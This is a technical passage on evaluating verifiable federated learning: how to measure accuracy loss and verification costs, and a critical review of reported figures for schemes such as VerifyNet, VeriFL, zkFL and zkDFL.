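Even a scheme that tolerates dropouts trains on less data when clients drop out, and the missing clients may not be typical. For example, a rural clinic with a poor connection may have different patients from city hospitals. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that dropouts change the distribution of the training data without warning and can interfere with convergence. Most of the AI-conference papers it surveyed ignored such failures, and only two tested slow or missing clients.

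The FedAvg reference should lose the same clients in the same rounds. Otherwise, the scheme's measured accuracy loss will include the effect of dropouts that would have hurt FedAvg just as much. A dropout test can also reveal a wrong divisor. If 5 of 100 clients drop out and the program still divides the sum by 100, every parameter comes out 5% too small. In Zhou's equal-weight version, the computation server tells the clients how many updates it added, but the tag covers only the sum, so a wrong count would pass the check.

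The combining rule can reduce accuracy more than any of these factors. Sorting and pairwise comparisons take a lot of computation to prove, so *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses cosine similarity and a threshold instead of FLAegis, the same team's earlier method. Averaged over all attack experiments, accuracy was 2.67 points below the attack-free reference with the provable rule and 1.82 points below it with FLAegis, which suggests that making the rule provable lowered accuracy by a little under one point.

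A threshold rule can also reject honest clients when there are no attackers. Suppose five honest hospitals have similarities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.78. One variant of the scheme sets the threshold at the mean, 0.92, and rejects the last hospital, as would the prototype's fixed threshold of 0.903. If the first four hospitals trained alone, the mean would be 0.955 and two of them would be rejected, although their similarities barely differ. The scheme's designers recognise that a forced split can exclude up to half of the honest clients, and offer an optional test for whether to split at all. The accuracy experiments used a fixed threshold without the optional parts.

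In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), each participant instead proves its model's loss (a measure of error) on a private batch of its own test data. Participants then build on the valid updates with the lowest losses. This can go wrong when participants hold different kinds of data. Someone who has only images of the digit 3 could train a model that always answers "3". Its loss on the private batch would be close to zero and the proof would be valid, but the model would recognise only about a tenth of all digits. Tests that split the data randomly among participants would hide this weakness.

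### Participant count and uneven data

Accuracy often changes with the number of clients for reasons unrelated to verification. *Momentum Gradient Descent Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (2022) reports higher accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) as the number of clients rises from 10 to 30, 50 and 100. Clients in this system add random noise to protect their privacy. The paper attributes the improvement to the extra training data that more clients bring and to averaging over more clients, which reduces the noise. If each client adds the same amount of noise, going from 10 clients to 100 would reduce the averaged noise to about a third. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributes.

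An evaluator can instead hold the total data constant, but each client then trains less as the number of clients grows. With 60,000 images and batches of 10, each of 10 clients takes 600 training steps per pass over its data, while each of 100 clients takes only 60, so the model may be less accurate after the same number of rounds. Either design works if the evaluator also runs FedAvg at every value of N and compares its accuracy with the verifiable scheme's at each one. If FedAvg falls from 97% to 94% and the verifiable scheme falls from 96.9% to 93.9%, verification did not cause the fall, because it lowers accuracy by 0.1 points in both cases.

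Uneven data needs the same treatment. Chai and colleagues distinguish two main kinds. In label skew, clients hold different mixes of classes. Researchers usually simulate this with MNIST by giving each client only some of the digits. In feature skew, the classes are the same but the examples look different, as in FEMNIST, which has different writers' versions of the same characters. Both kinds can make the clients' models diverge during local training, and more local training between rounds makes this worse.

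Uneven data should affect FedAvg and the verifiable run equally if the scheme proves an exact sum, but it may widen the gap between them if the scheme rejects unusual updates. Suppose FedAvg and a scheme of the second kind both reach 98% accuracy with a random split, but with skewed labels FedAvg reaches 93% and the scheme 89%. The skew lowers FedAvg's accuracy by five points, and the scheme's rejection rule lowers it by another four. An evaluator who ran only the skewed test might attribute all nine points to the scheme, and one who ran only the random test would conclude that the scheme doesn't reduce accuracy. Separating the two effects requires four runs, with FedAvg and the scheme each tested on both splits.

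### Choosing the reference

Chai and colleagues recommend comparing federated accuracy with central and local accuracy. Central accuracy comes from pooling all the data in one place and is normally the upper limit. Local accuracy comes from clients that train alone, and a federated model that doesn't beat it is not worth using. They also found that few studies explain how they average accuracy over clients. If one client gets 95% on 900 test examples and another gets 60% on 100, weighting by examples gives 91.5%, while a plain mean gives 77.5%. Chai and colleagues prefer weighting by examples and suggest reporting small clients separately if the system is meant to help them. Reporting both seems sensible for hospitals, since a good overall average can hide poor results at a small clinic.

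Different baselines test different things, and published evaluations often include only one. *Training of Classification Models via Federated Learning and Homomorphic Encryption* compares encrypted federated training with clients that train alone, which shows whether joining helps but not how encryption affects accuracy. Taherpour and Wang report higher accuracy than two other blockchain-based systems, Blade-FL and ChainFL. Those systems choose and combine updates differently, so the advantage may come from the selection rule rather than the proofs. *VCFedAdam* combines verification with compression and with FedAdam, a rule that adapts the server's step for each parameter. Comparing it with FedAvg would mix the effects of all three, so uncompressed FedAdam without verification would be a better baseline.

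The clearest way to locate a loss is to add the parts of a scheme one at a time.

| Run | What the gap to the previous run measures |
|---|---|
| Plain FedAvg | Starting point |
| Add the scheme's clipping and rounding | Cost of encoding |
| Remove the clients that dropped out | Cost of missing data |
| Use the scheme's rule for choosing, weighting and combining updates | Cost of the provable rule |
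| Add the proofs and checks | Should be zero unless checks reject honest clients or the program has a bug |

Only the last run needs any cryptography, so the others are cheap enough to repeat many times.

### When accuracy hides the result

Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. Zhang and Yu cite a study of industrial device failure that used precision, recall and F1 score as well as accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 devices are about to fail, a model that never predicts a failure is 98% accurate but finds none of the failing devices. A second model that flags 30 devices, 15 of them correctly, is also 98% accurate, because it makes 15 false alarms and misses 5 failures.

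Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is 15 out of 30, or 50%, for the second model. Recall is the share of real failures that the model finds, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.6. The first model has a recall of zero. Medical studies often use the term "sensitivity" for recall. *Training of Classification Models via Federated Learning and Homomorphic Encryption* reports it together with precision and ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

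These measures matter most for schemes that clip or reject updates. If only one hospital in ten treats a certain disease and the scheme keeps rejecting its updates, overall accuracy may fall by a fraction of a point while recall for that disease drops sharply. With several classes, an evaluator should report recall for each class, for both the scheme and its reference. A plain accuracy curve is enough when the classes are of similar size, as in MNIST, and the scheme doesn't select among clients.

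### How many runs a one-point gap needs

Two runs of the same program with different seeds rarely reach the same accuracy. Fixing the seeds removes some of this variation, but tiny rounding differences can still grow over thousands of training steps and make the runs diverge. The evaluator therefore has to run both the scheme and its reference with several seeds, which also change the data split, and calculate the accuracy gap between them for each seed.

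The average gap is less reliable when the gaps vary more between pairs. The margins below are for 95% confidence, with the spread of the gaps measured as a standard deviation.

| Pairs of runs | Margin if the spread is 0.5 points | Margin if the spread is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±1.24 | ±2.48 |
| 5 | ±0.62 | ±1.24 |
| 10 | ±0.36 | ±0.72 |

A one-point accuracy gap over three pairs of runs means little, whether the spread between pairs is half a point or a full point. Five pairs are enough if the spread is half a point, and ten if it is a full point. Evaluators can estimate the spread in advance by running plain FedAvg against itself with different seeds. Three noisy pairs with no clear difference don't show that a scheme preserves accuracy. To support a finding of no loss, the whole margin of error around the measured gap has to lie within a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as half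 a point either way.

Running more seeds cannot make up for a small test set, because every run reuses the same examples. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 92%, the random choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about half a point. *Advancing Federated Learning through Verifiable Computations and Homomorphic Encryption* tests a scheme on a two-class task from the IRIS collection, which has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. It reports 90% accuracy with one client and with three. Keeping two species would leave 100 flowers, and if 20 of them formed the test set, one flower would change accuracy by five points, so even repeated runs could not detect a one-point loss.

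## Planning the cost measurements: what to time, count and vary

Verification can make federated learning impractical even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, for example if a phone needs an hour to prove one minute of training. To measure the overhead, an evaluator runs the same training with and without the verification steps and records the extra time, memory, data transfer and fees. Both runs need the same privacy protection. If only the verifiable run uses secure aggregation, the difference will include its overhead too.

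### Time and memory

Besides proving and checking, most schemes have a setup stage, which creates keys and public parameters and usually runs once. An evaluator should time all three stages separately for the clients and the server, because the work falls on different machines. In a system with 100 clients, a server that proves its sum produces one proof, and every client checks it. If the clients prove their training, the server checks 100 proofs. If every client also checks all the others, the clients perform 100 × 99 = 9,900 checks a round between them. For this reason, *Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a survey of systems for known organisations such as hospitals, ranks fast checking slightly above fast proving.

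*Community Proposal* (Benarroch, Nicolas and colleagues, 2020), a draft framework for benchmarking proof systems, points out that many papers time only the check of the proof and leave out the time the verifier needs to process its input. If the check takes 5 ms but the verifier must first hash a 4 MB model at 400 MB per second, the hashing adds 10 ms, and verification takes three times as long as the published figure.

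Memory often limits a prover before time does. If a proof needs 2 KB of memory per parameter, a model with 100,000 parameters takes 200 MB and one with 10 million takes 20 GB. A client with 16 GB could not produce the second proof, even with unlimited time. Benarroch and colleagues suggest measuring the largest claim a system can prove within, say, 30 minutes and 16 GB. Some optimisations speed up the prover by using more memory, so time and memory should be measured in the same run. *Yoimiya* (2025), a framework for producing proofs efficiently, separates the memory for generating a proof from the total, which includes the keys and the system of equations. The total determines whether a client can take part.

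In a simulation, one computer often runs all the clients, which complicates the timing. If 100 simulated clients each work for 30 seconds and run one after another, a round takes 50 minutes. Real clients would work at the same time, so the round would last about as long as the slowest client plus the server's work. FedEval, Chai and colleagues' evaluation platform, reports both durations. It runs each client in a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of the processor and memory. It also records when the server sends the model, when the client receives it, when the client sends its update and when the update arrives. The client's computation time is the interval between receiving the model and sending the update. That interval covers both training and proving, so an evaluator needs two more timestamps, at the start and end of the proof, to separate them.

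Repeated measurements show how much timings vary. *VeilFL* (2026), a scheme for holding anonymous clients accountable, reports medians and interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half) over 50 to 200 samples per operation, on one processor thread. It states that the timings exclude setup, networking, training, storage and PINE, a protocol it builds on. They therefore don't measure the time a whole round takes.

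### Bytes and fees

Suppose a model has one million parameters of 4 bytes each, so each client uploads 4 MB per round. One scheme adds a 16-byte tag regardless of the update's length, while another adds a 32-byte commitment for every parameter.

| | One client, one round | 100 clients, one round | 100 clients, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 4 MB | 400 MB | 120 GB |
| Extra for one 16-byte tag | 16 bytes | 1.6 KB | 480 KB |
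| Extra for a commitment per parameter | 32 MB | 3.2 GB | 960 GB |

The commitments are eight times as large as the update. At one megabyte per second, they lengthen the upload from 4 to 36 seconds, while the tag makes no noticeable difference.

Downloads can be even larger. If each client fetches the other 99 clients' commitments to check the total itself, it downloads about 3.2 GB per round, and the server sends out about 317 GB. With tags, each client would download 1,584 bytes. Counting only uploads would miss most of the traffic in the commitment scheme. The evaluator should also count the data the parties must store, such as proofs that an auditor may want to check later.

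Chai and colleagues advise against estimating traffic from the size of objects in a program's memory, because different tools give different results and can't measure every object accurately. FedEval instead counts the bytes that pass through each container's virtual network card.

If a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) checks the proofs, the main cost is a fee. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, the fee depends on the work done, which is measured in units called gas. If one check uses a million gas, at a billionth of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, it costs $3. With 100 clients and 100 rounds, one check per client per round costs $30,000 in total. Prices change constantly, so an evaluator should report the gas used and the number of checks as well as any amount in dollars.

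Gas figures also depend on where the proof is checked. Rizzini and colleagues, two of whom work at Horizen Labs, expect large savings from batching proofs and from specialised networks such as Horizen Labs' zkVerify. Korneev and Ramon write that blockchain schemes appear to require little computation from clients partly because the comparison leaves out the many machines in the network that repeat the same computation.

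### Varying the number of clients and the update size

Cost tests need the same two sweeps as accuracy tests, one over d with N fixed and one over N with d fixed. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* runs both and finds that its types of proof scale differently, so each type needs its own curve.

According to Rizzini and colleagues, the cost of proving correct training grows with the model size, the size of the client's dataset and the number of passes over it. Claims about this cost therefore require varying all three. A test with 60 examples per client is a poor guide to the cost for a hospital with 60,000, even if d is realistic.

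Varying both N and d matters because a sweep over only one can make two schemes look alike. Suppose the work is proportional to N + d in one scheme and to N × d in another. With N fixed at 100, the work in both schemes grows in proportion to d when d is large. When N doubles to 200 at a million parameters, the first scheme's work rises by 0.01% and the second's doubles.

Two measurements give a scaling exponent. If the time t is proportional to d^p, then

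$$p = \frac{\log(t_2/t_1)}{\log(d_2/d_1)}$$

If d rises tenfold and the time rises from 3 to 30 seconds, p is 1. If the time rises to 300 seconds instead, p is 2.

Timings at two neighbouring sizes are not enough to estimate how a scheme's running time grows. Zhou's scheme takes 8.21 ms to produce a proof at one size and 15.65 ms at twice that size, which gives an exponent of 0.93, close to proportional growth. RVFL, an older scheme in the same comparison, has an exponent of 3.2 between 20,000 and 40,000 numbers but 0.87 between 40,000 and 80,000. Its exponent over the whole range is about 2.0, which matches its theoretical formula. Going from 80,000 numbers to a million would multiply RVFL's time by about 3,200, 9 or 156 under these three exponents respectively.

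Fixed overhead can also distort the exponent. Suppose a proof takes 4 seconds plus 1 second per 100,000 parameters. It takes 5 seconds at 100,000 parameters and 6 seconds at 200,000, which gives an exponent of 0.26. Extrapolating with that exponent to 10 million parameters predicts 17 seconds, but the proof would take 104. An evaluator should therefore measure at least four or five sizes spread over a wide range, including the size of the model in the accuracy test.

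Formulas such as O(d), which means that work grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters, d, don't show how much work each parameter takes. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lets two servers check each other's work for three attack-resistant combining rules. Per entry, a check takes one exponentiation for the trimmed mean, two for FLTrust, and one exponentiation plus one pairing for Krum. A pairing typically takes about ten times as long as an exponentiation, so checking Krum takes about 11 times as long as checking the trimmed mean, even though all three rules are O(d). With a million parameters split between the servers and 0.1 ms per exponentiation, a check would take 50 seconds for the trimmed mean and about nine minutes for Krum. Operation counts don't depend on the computer, so they are worth reporting alongside timings.

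Korneev and Ramon give the same cost formulas for VerifyNet and VerSA, although VerSA's designers measured costs that were orders of magnitude lower than VerifyNet's. Formulas can also rank schemes wrongly. *Understanding zk-SNARKs* (2025) ran several proof systems on three sample programs on one server and found that the systems with the best theoretical complexity did not always perform best.

### Choices that flatter a result

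Leaving out setup can reverse a comparison. Korneev and Ramon analyse how many computation steps to put in each proof. For proof systems with constant-size proofs and public parameters that grow with the computation, the storage required, if both parts cost the same per byte, is

$$\text{storage}(k) = kP + \frac{n}{k}\,s$$

where n is the number of steps, k the number of steps per proof, P the size of the parameters per step and s the size of a proof. Take a million steps, 1 MB of parameters per step and 400-byte proofs. With 1,000 steps per proof, the proofs take up only 0.4 MB, but the parameters need 1 GB. The minimum is at k = √(ns/P) = 20, where the proofs and the parameters take 20 MB each. An evaluation that ignored setup would recommend the largest k that fits in memory. Some proof systems also need a new setup for every circuit (the system of equations that represents the computation),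 so a hospital consortium that changes its network has to pay this "one-time" cost again.

Reporting verification without proving is also misleading, since a proof that takes 5 ms to check may take ten minutes to produce.

A short proving time per round can still add up to a long run. At 40 seconds per round, 300 rounds of proving take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the scheme's combining rule needs 360 rounds to reach the same accuracy, proving takes four hours, and the clients also train for longer. Plotting accuracy against total time and total data, as Chai and colleagues describe, shows both effects. Per-round figures can also leave out delays in detecting errors. Clients in VeriFL can check many rounds together, which reduces the work per round. But if they check every 50 rounds, a false total in the first round can affect training for 49 more before anyone notices.

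Timing proofs on a smaller model than the one trained has a similar effect. Zhou compares proof times for up to 80,000 numbers, but both networks in its accuracy tests are larger, and the CIFAR-10 network is nearly seven times that size. *VeilFL* times its main operations at d = 1,000. Extrapolating to the full size may be reasonable for a simple linear tag, but a more complex proof could run out of memory well before then.

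Almost any scheme can look fast next to a slow predecessor. Suppose a new scheme takes 10 ms at 20,000 parameters and scales linearly with the number of parameters d, while an old one takes 100 ms and scales with d². The new scheme is 10 times faster at that size, but 500 times faster at a million parameters, where it takes 0.5 seconds and the old one takes 250 seconds. Both speedups are correct, and a researcher can report a larger one by increasing d. The useful comparison is with the fastest scheme that proves the same claim under similar assumptions and has no known security flaw.

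Measuring only time or only traffic can also hide overhead, since a scheme can often reduce one by increasing the other. Chai and colleagues found that about 75% of the federated learning studies they surveyed did not evaluate both.

### What published figures leave out

Rizzini and colleagues compiled the costs of the 13 systems in their survey and concluded that a strict comparison "isn't feasible", because the experiments differ widely and key measurements are often missing. Their overhead table has 36 rows, each for one claim in one test setting, and six cost columns. Of the 216 cells, 100 are marked "n.d." because the original paper gives no figure, and 20 contain a dash because the cost doesn't apply. About half of the applicable figures are therefore missing.

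| Cost | Reported | Not disclosed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Verifier | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| Prover | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Upload | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| Broadcast | 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Size of the evidence | 17 | 19 | 0 |

All but three rows of the table have at least one undisclosed cost. Researchers reported proving time for these systems more often than checking time. Rizzini and colleagues explain that some papers include the check in the aggregation step and don't time it separately. The table has no column for peak memory.

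In 11 of the 13 rows with an upload figure, that figure equals the evidence size because the original paper combined the two, so adding the columns would count the same bytes twice. One system's setup time of 130 ms appears in three rows, one for each claim it supports. Another system's proof sizes are in "Kb", which normally means kilobits, while most others are in "KB", or kilobytes. If the unit is literal, a proof of 33.3 Kb is 4.2 KB.

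The tests themselves range from tiny classifiers to a language model, and from laptops to data-centre hardware.

| System | Model | Clients × rounds | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPPFL | Linear regression | Not disclosed × 500 | Intel Xeon Gold 5128, 4 GB |
| ACORN | ResNet-20, for images | 500 × 160 | Intel Core i7-1185G7, 16 GB |
| zkFL | ResNet-50, for images | 32 × 100 | NVIDIA Tesla T4, 16 GB |
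| VerifiableFL | GPT-2, for text | 4 × 10 | AMD EPYC 7763v, NVIDIA H100 |
| Federify | Naive Bayes classifier | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Seven of the 36 rows omit the number of clients. Two zkPPFL rows list 90,000 as the number of rounds, but this is the number of separate proofs (75 training samples × 1,200 iterations).

Timings are difficult to correct for hardware afterwards. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) ran two families of zero-knowledge proof on four machines. The zk-SNARK proof was always 384 bytes and the zk-STARK proof about 68.6 KB, but the time to produce them varied greatly between machines.

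| Machine | zk-SNARK | zk-STARK | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 | 0.055 s | 3.81 s | 69 |
| Raspberry Pi | 1.05 s | 2.95 s | 2.8 |
| Ubuntu computer | 3.37 s | 26.54 s | 7.9 |
| PPC64 computer | 1.35 s | 31.04 s | 23 |

The zk-SNARK took 61 times as long on the slowest machine as on the fastest. The gap between the two families ranged from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 69, so no single conversion factor would make results from different machines comparable. The Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, ran both proofs faster than the Ubuntu machine, which suggests that the software mattered as well as the processor. The implementation lacked standard optimisations, so better code might change these ratios.

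### A shared benchmark and a minimum report

Rizzini and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that tests verifiable training within federated learning. They argue that it would help show whether the more resource-intensive claims are practical for large populations of phones or only for small groups of organisations. Existing tests can rarely show this because about 60% of the studies that Chai and colleagues surveyed used fewer than 100 clients.

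Researchers studying general proof systems have already built tools of this kind. Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues developed *zk-Bench* (2024) because researchers often produced results in isolation and left out details needed to reproduce them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) ran a range of proof software on one desktop computer and averaged ten runs of each test. It acknowledges that no completely fair benchmark exists and leaves out memory and bandwidth.

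Benarroch and colleagues warn that a rigid benchmark could favour some designs over others, and that designers could tune a system by hand for the test until the results no longer predicted its performance elsewhere. They propose a few tasks that are already useful in practice, each defined at several levels of detail. For federated learning, one task could be to prove that 100 updates of a million numbers each were summed correctly. A strict version would fix the encoding and the security level, while a looser one would let designers choose the encoding.

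Fixed tasks would make the cost measurements comparable, but only if researchers also reported them in full. A useful report needs at least the following entries.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement, the prover, the verifier and the assumptions about cheating |
| Scale | N, d, rounds, examples per client and local passes, with the same model as in the accuracy test |
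| Equipment | Processor, threads, graphics card, memory, software versions and security level |
| Setup | Time, size of the public parameters, and the events that require a new setup |
| Client and server time | Proving and checking separately for each, including the time to process inputs |
| Peak memory | The total for each prover and verifier |
| Data | Bytes uploaded, broadcast and stored, with the proof separate from the update |
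| Blockchain fees | Gas per check, checks per round and the network |
| Scaling | Time, memory and data for at least four values of d and four of N |
| Whole run | Total time, data and fees until the model reaches a stated accuracy |
| Baselines | Plain federated learning, the same privacy protection without proofs, and the fastest sound rival, all on the same machine |
| Repetition | Number of runs, the median and the spread |

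## The measured cost of proving that updates were added correctly

Adding up updates takes very little computation. In Zhou's tests, one server spends 270 ms combining about 950 updates of 20,000 numbers each, or 14 nanoseconds per addition, including some time spent on the tags. At that rate, adding 100 updates of a million numbers would take 1.4 seconds. Any proof of the sum has to improve on the simple alternative of giving the verifier all the updates and letting it repeat this quick addition.

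### Hashing every parameter: VerifyNet and VeriFL

VerifyNet, first published in 2019, checks the total with a homomorphic hash, which means that multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum. A toy version assigns each parameter a public base, here 2 and 3, raises each base to the parameter's value, multiplies the results and keeps the remainder after division by 23. The updates from the linear-tag example, (3, 5), (2, 1) and (4, 6), then hash to 12, 12 and 3. The product of these hashes is 432, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the true total (9, 12) also hashes to 18. The false total (9, 13) hashes to 8. Clients 1 and 2 have the same hash only because this toy hash has just 11 possible values. A real hash has so many possible values that finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

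This toy hash needs one exponentiation per parameter. VerifyNet's hash also needs bilinear pairings for every entry, and Zhang and Yu identify these as the reason it takes so much computation. If an exponentiation takes 0.1 ms and a pairing takes 1 ms, one of each per parameter would take about 18 minutes for a million parameters. According to Korneev and Ramon, VerifyNet's clients also send five extra values with their gradients, and this traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d. If each parameter has its own five 32-byte values, a client sends another 160 MB with a 4 MB update.

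VeriFL (2020) greatly reduced the traffic. Each client commits to a single hash of its update, and the other clients later multiply the hashes and compare the product with the hash of the total. With 1,000 clients and 32-byte hashes, each client downloads about 32 KB, regardless of model size. The download grows with the number of clients, so the method suits a few hospitals training a large model better than a million phones training a small one.

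A VeriFL client hashes two long lists per round, its own update and the total. When it checks many rounds together, it gives each round a random coefficient and hashes the weighted sum of the totals once. The coefficients have to be random because errors could otherwise cancel. If the server added 1 to a parameter in one round and subtracted 1 in the next, a plain sum over both rounds would still be correct. With coefficients of 3 and 8, the combined error is 3 − 8 = −5, and the check fails.

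Korneev and Ramon give the client's work per round as O(N + d/E) when it checks E rounds together. That formula seems to omit the hash of the client's own update, which the client must still compute every round. At 100 seconds per hash, a client spends 200 seconds per round without batching and 102 seconds when it batches 50 rounds. Batching therefore cuts the time by about half, not by the factor of 50 that the formula suggests for large models.

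### Linear checks: VerSA and the two-server tags

VerSA, first published in 2021, replaced exponentiations with ordinary multiplications. All clients generate the same secret lists of numbers from a shared seed and use them to compute a second version of their update. For example, if the secrets for one parameter are 7 and 20, each client multiplies its value by 7 and adds 20, so three clients with values of 3, 2 and 4 get 41, 34 and 48. The server reports the sum of each version, 9 and 123, and the clients check that 7 × 9 + 3 × 20 = 123.

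The check needs only a few simple operations per parameter, but it roughly doubles a client's upload because the second version is as long as the first. VerSA is much faster than VerifyNet, but others later reported flaws that make it a poor baseline.

Zhou's scheme, from May 2026, needs no second version of the update because each client's tag is a single 8-byte number. Zhou implemented it in Python on a 2 GHz Intel Xeon Gold 6145 with 512 GB of memory, running every client and server as a separate single-threaded process. The tests below used 1,000 clients, of which 5% dropped out.

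| Parameters | Client makes its tag | Servers combine the tags | Client checks the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8.2 ms | 80 ms | 9.5 ms |
| 40,000 | 15.7 ms | 79 ms | 18.1 ms |
| 80,000 | 32.3 ms | 83 ms | 38.0 ms |

The client spends about 0.4 microseconds per parameter making the tag and slightly more checking the total. The servers' work on the tags doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because each client's tag is a single number.

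Zhou also reports 18 ms of client computation per round at 20,000 parameters. This figure appears to include the 9.5 ms check, since making the tag and checking the total add up to 17.7 ms. Almost all of the client's computation is therefore for verification, and hiding the update takes well under a millisecond. The verification server takes 384 ms to regenerate every client's mask, each as long as the model, and the two servers together take about 650 ms per round.

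OPSA, a rival scheme that relies on trusted hardware, needs 144 ms on the client in its faster version, eight times as long as Zhou's. Zhou took that figure from OPSA's paper because the code is not public and he had no suitable hardware, so the ratio reflects differences in machines and programming as well as in method. The comparison with RVFL does not have this problem because Zhou ran it himself. RVFL needs 5.3 seconds for the check that takes his scheme 9.5 ms.

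Each client in Zhou's system sends 156 KB for 20,000 parameters, or 8 bytes per parameter. Ordinary federated learning usually sends 4 bytes, so the encoding doubles the traffic, although Zhou describes the upload as no larger than a plain one. The tag adds almost nothing to the upload size.

### A general proof of the sum: zkFL

In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the server produces a general zero-knowledge proof. Each client makes a Pedersen commitment to every parameter, signs the commitments, and sends them to the server with the signature, the update itself and the random numbers it used. The server proves that each commitment matches its update, that the total is the sum of the updates, and that each client signed its own commitments. The server sees every update in plain form, so zkFL hides the updates only from other clients and outsiders.

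Wang and colleagues' prototype uses Halo2, a proof system from the Zcash cryptocurrency. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 32 clients. The only hardware they name is an NVIDIA Tesla T4 graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so it is unclear which processor ran the cryptography. Clients needed 10 to 20 minutes to make their commitments for ResNet18 and 25 to 45 minutes for ResNet34. For ResNet50, the server took 54.7 minutes to produce a proof, and checking it took about half as long.

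In their 2026 survey, Rizzini and colleagues tabulate zkFL's overhead for 32 clients and 100 rounds. With ResNet18, committing, proving and checking take 32 to 43 minutes per round in total. Over 100 rounds, this adds 54 to 71 hours to the training time. With ResNet50, proving and checking alone would take nearly six days.

A simple test of such figures is whether they grow in step with the number of parameters.

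| | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11,181,642 | 23,528,522 | 2.1 |
| Proof size | 299 KB | 628 KB | 2.1 |
| Commitments, Wang and colleagues | 238 MB | 497 MB | 2.1 |
| Extra upload, Rizzini and colleagues | 44 MB | 491 MB | 11.2 |
| Time to prove | 15 min | 55 min | 3.7 |
| Time to check | 7.5 min | 27 min | 3.6 |

With one commitment per parameter, the total size of the commitments can't grow 11-fold when the number of parameters only doubles. The 44 MB entry is almost exactly the size of an ordinary ResNet18 update, which has 11.18 million parameters at 4 bytes each. The survey most likely lists the plain update for ResNet18 and the commitments for ResNet50, so 238 MB is the better figure for an evaluator to use.

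Even that figure is doubtful. It works out at 21 bytes per parameter, but a commitment on the elliptic curve that zkFL uses normally takes 32 bytes, which would make 358 MB for ResNet18 and 753 MB for ResNet50. Wang and colleagues also list the plain updates at 21 bytes per parameter, about five times the usual size. Their figure for DenseNet169 is 558 MB, or 45 bytes per parameter, more than twice the size expected from the other five networks.

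The times are harder to explain. In many proof systems, the work grows slightly faster than the size of the computation, but that would raise the ratio only from 2.1 to about 2.2. Halo2 also rounds the size of the computation up to a power of two. Since ResNet50 has slightly more than twice as many parameters as ResNet18, it could need four times the space if ResNet18 almost filled the space allotted to it.

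The proof sizes suggest otherwise, because a single Halo2 proof hardly grows with the computation, yet in all six networks the proof is about 27 bytes per thousand parameters. Either the server produced many small proofs, each covering a fixed number of parameters, or Wang and colleagues calculated the sizes from the parameter count. In the first case, the time should also have grown 2.1-fold.

Two other figures suggest that conditions on the test machine affected the timings. Each commitment is a separate and identical operation, but ResNet34's commitments took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as ResNet18's for 1.9 times as many parameters. The survey also lists a language network whose 619 KB proof implies about 23.2 million parameters, almost as many as ResNet50, but its proof took 40 minutes instead of 55. The sum doesn't depend on how a network arranges its parameters, so a shortage of memory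 or other programs running at the same time may explain the differences. For planning, assuming a range of 80 to 140 microseconds per parameter is safer than extrapolating from either ResNet.

The survey's table omits some of the data that zkFL needs. The claim the server proves refers to every client's commitments, so a client needs all of them to check the proof. With 32 clients and ResNet50, the other 31 clients' commitments come to 15.4 GB per round, using Wang and colleagues' own sizes. The survey lists a broadcast of 492 MB, which seems to cover only the commitment to the total.

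A plain sum may not need a general proof. If the server also published the sum of the clients' random numbers, they could check the server's total against the product of the Pedersen commitments. Halo2 becomes useful for more complicated claims, such as that the server applied an attack-resistant combining rule.

### Fees on a blockchain: zkDFL

*zkDFL* (Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi, 2023) moves the check to a smart contract. The server computes a hash of each client's update and the average of the updates, and produces one proof that both calculations used the same updates. Each client hashes its own update and sends the hash to a contract, which adds up the hashes and compares the result with the server's figure. A second contract checks the proof. Rizzini and colleagues list the system under the name zkFDL.

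Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi compared this with a contract that adds up the updates itself. They ran the contracts on Ganache, which simulates an Ethereum blockchain on one computer, and averaged five runs. The dollar figures below assume $3 per million gas, the illustrative price from the example on blockchain fees.

| Clients | Contract adds the updates itself | zkDFL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 to 980 million gas ($480 to $2,940) | 1.4 million gas ($4.20) |
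| 20 | 320 million to 2 billion gas ($960 to $6,000) | 1.8 million gas ($5.40) |

These fees are for one round, and the ranges run from the smallest network to the largest. zkDFL's fee doesn't depend on the size of the network, because only hashes, the proof and a few public values reach the blockchain, but it does rise with the number of clients. Ten more clients add 0.4 million gas, so if the trend continues, a round with 100 clients would cost about 5 million gas, or $15.

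The fee is low, but the server has to do a lot of work. The networks are tiny, with 45 input features, 19 classes and between about 670 and 4,000 parameters. Even so, the proof for the largest one takes 812,000 equations and 5.25 GB of memory with 10 clients, and 1.6 million equations and about 12 GB with 20. If memory grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for ResNet18 with 10 clients would need more than 14 terabytes. Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi report no proving time.

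The equation counts also leave unclear how much of each update is hashed. MiMC7, the design's hash function, usually has 91 rounds, each of which raises a number to the seventh power using four multiplications, so hashing one number takes 364 equations. The reported totals are only about 17 to 20 equations per parameter per client. The circuit must therefore either pack many parameters into each hash input or do less hashing than the description implies. An evaluator would need to find out which before relying on the measurements, because the server could change any part of an update that the hash skipped.

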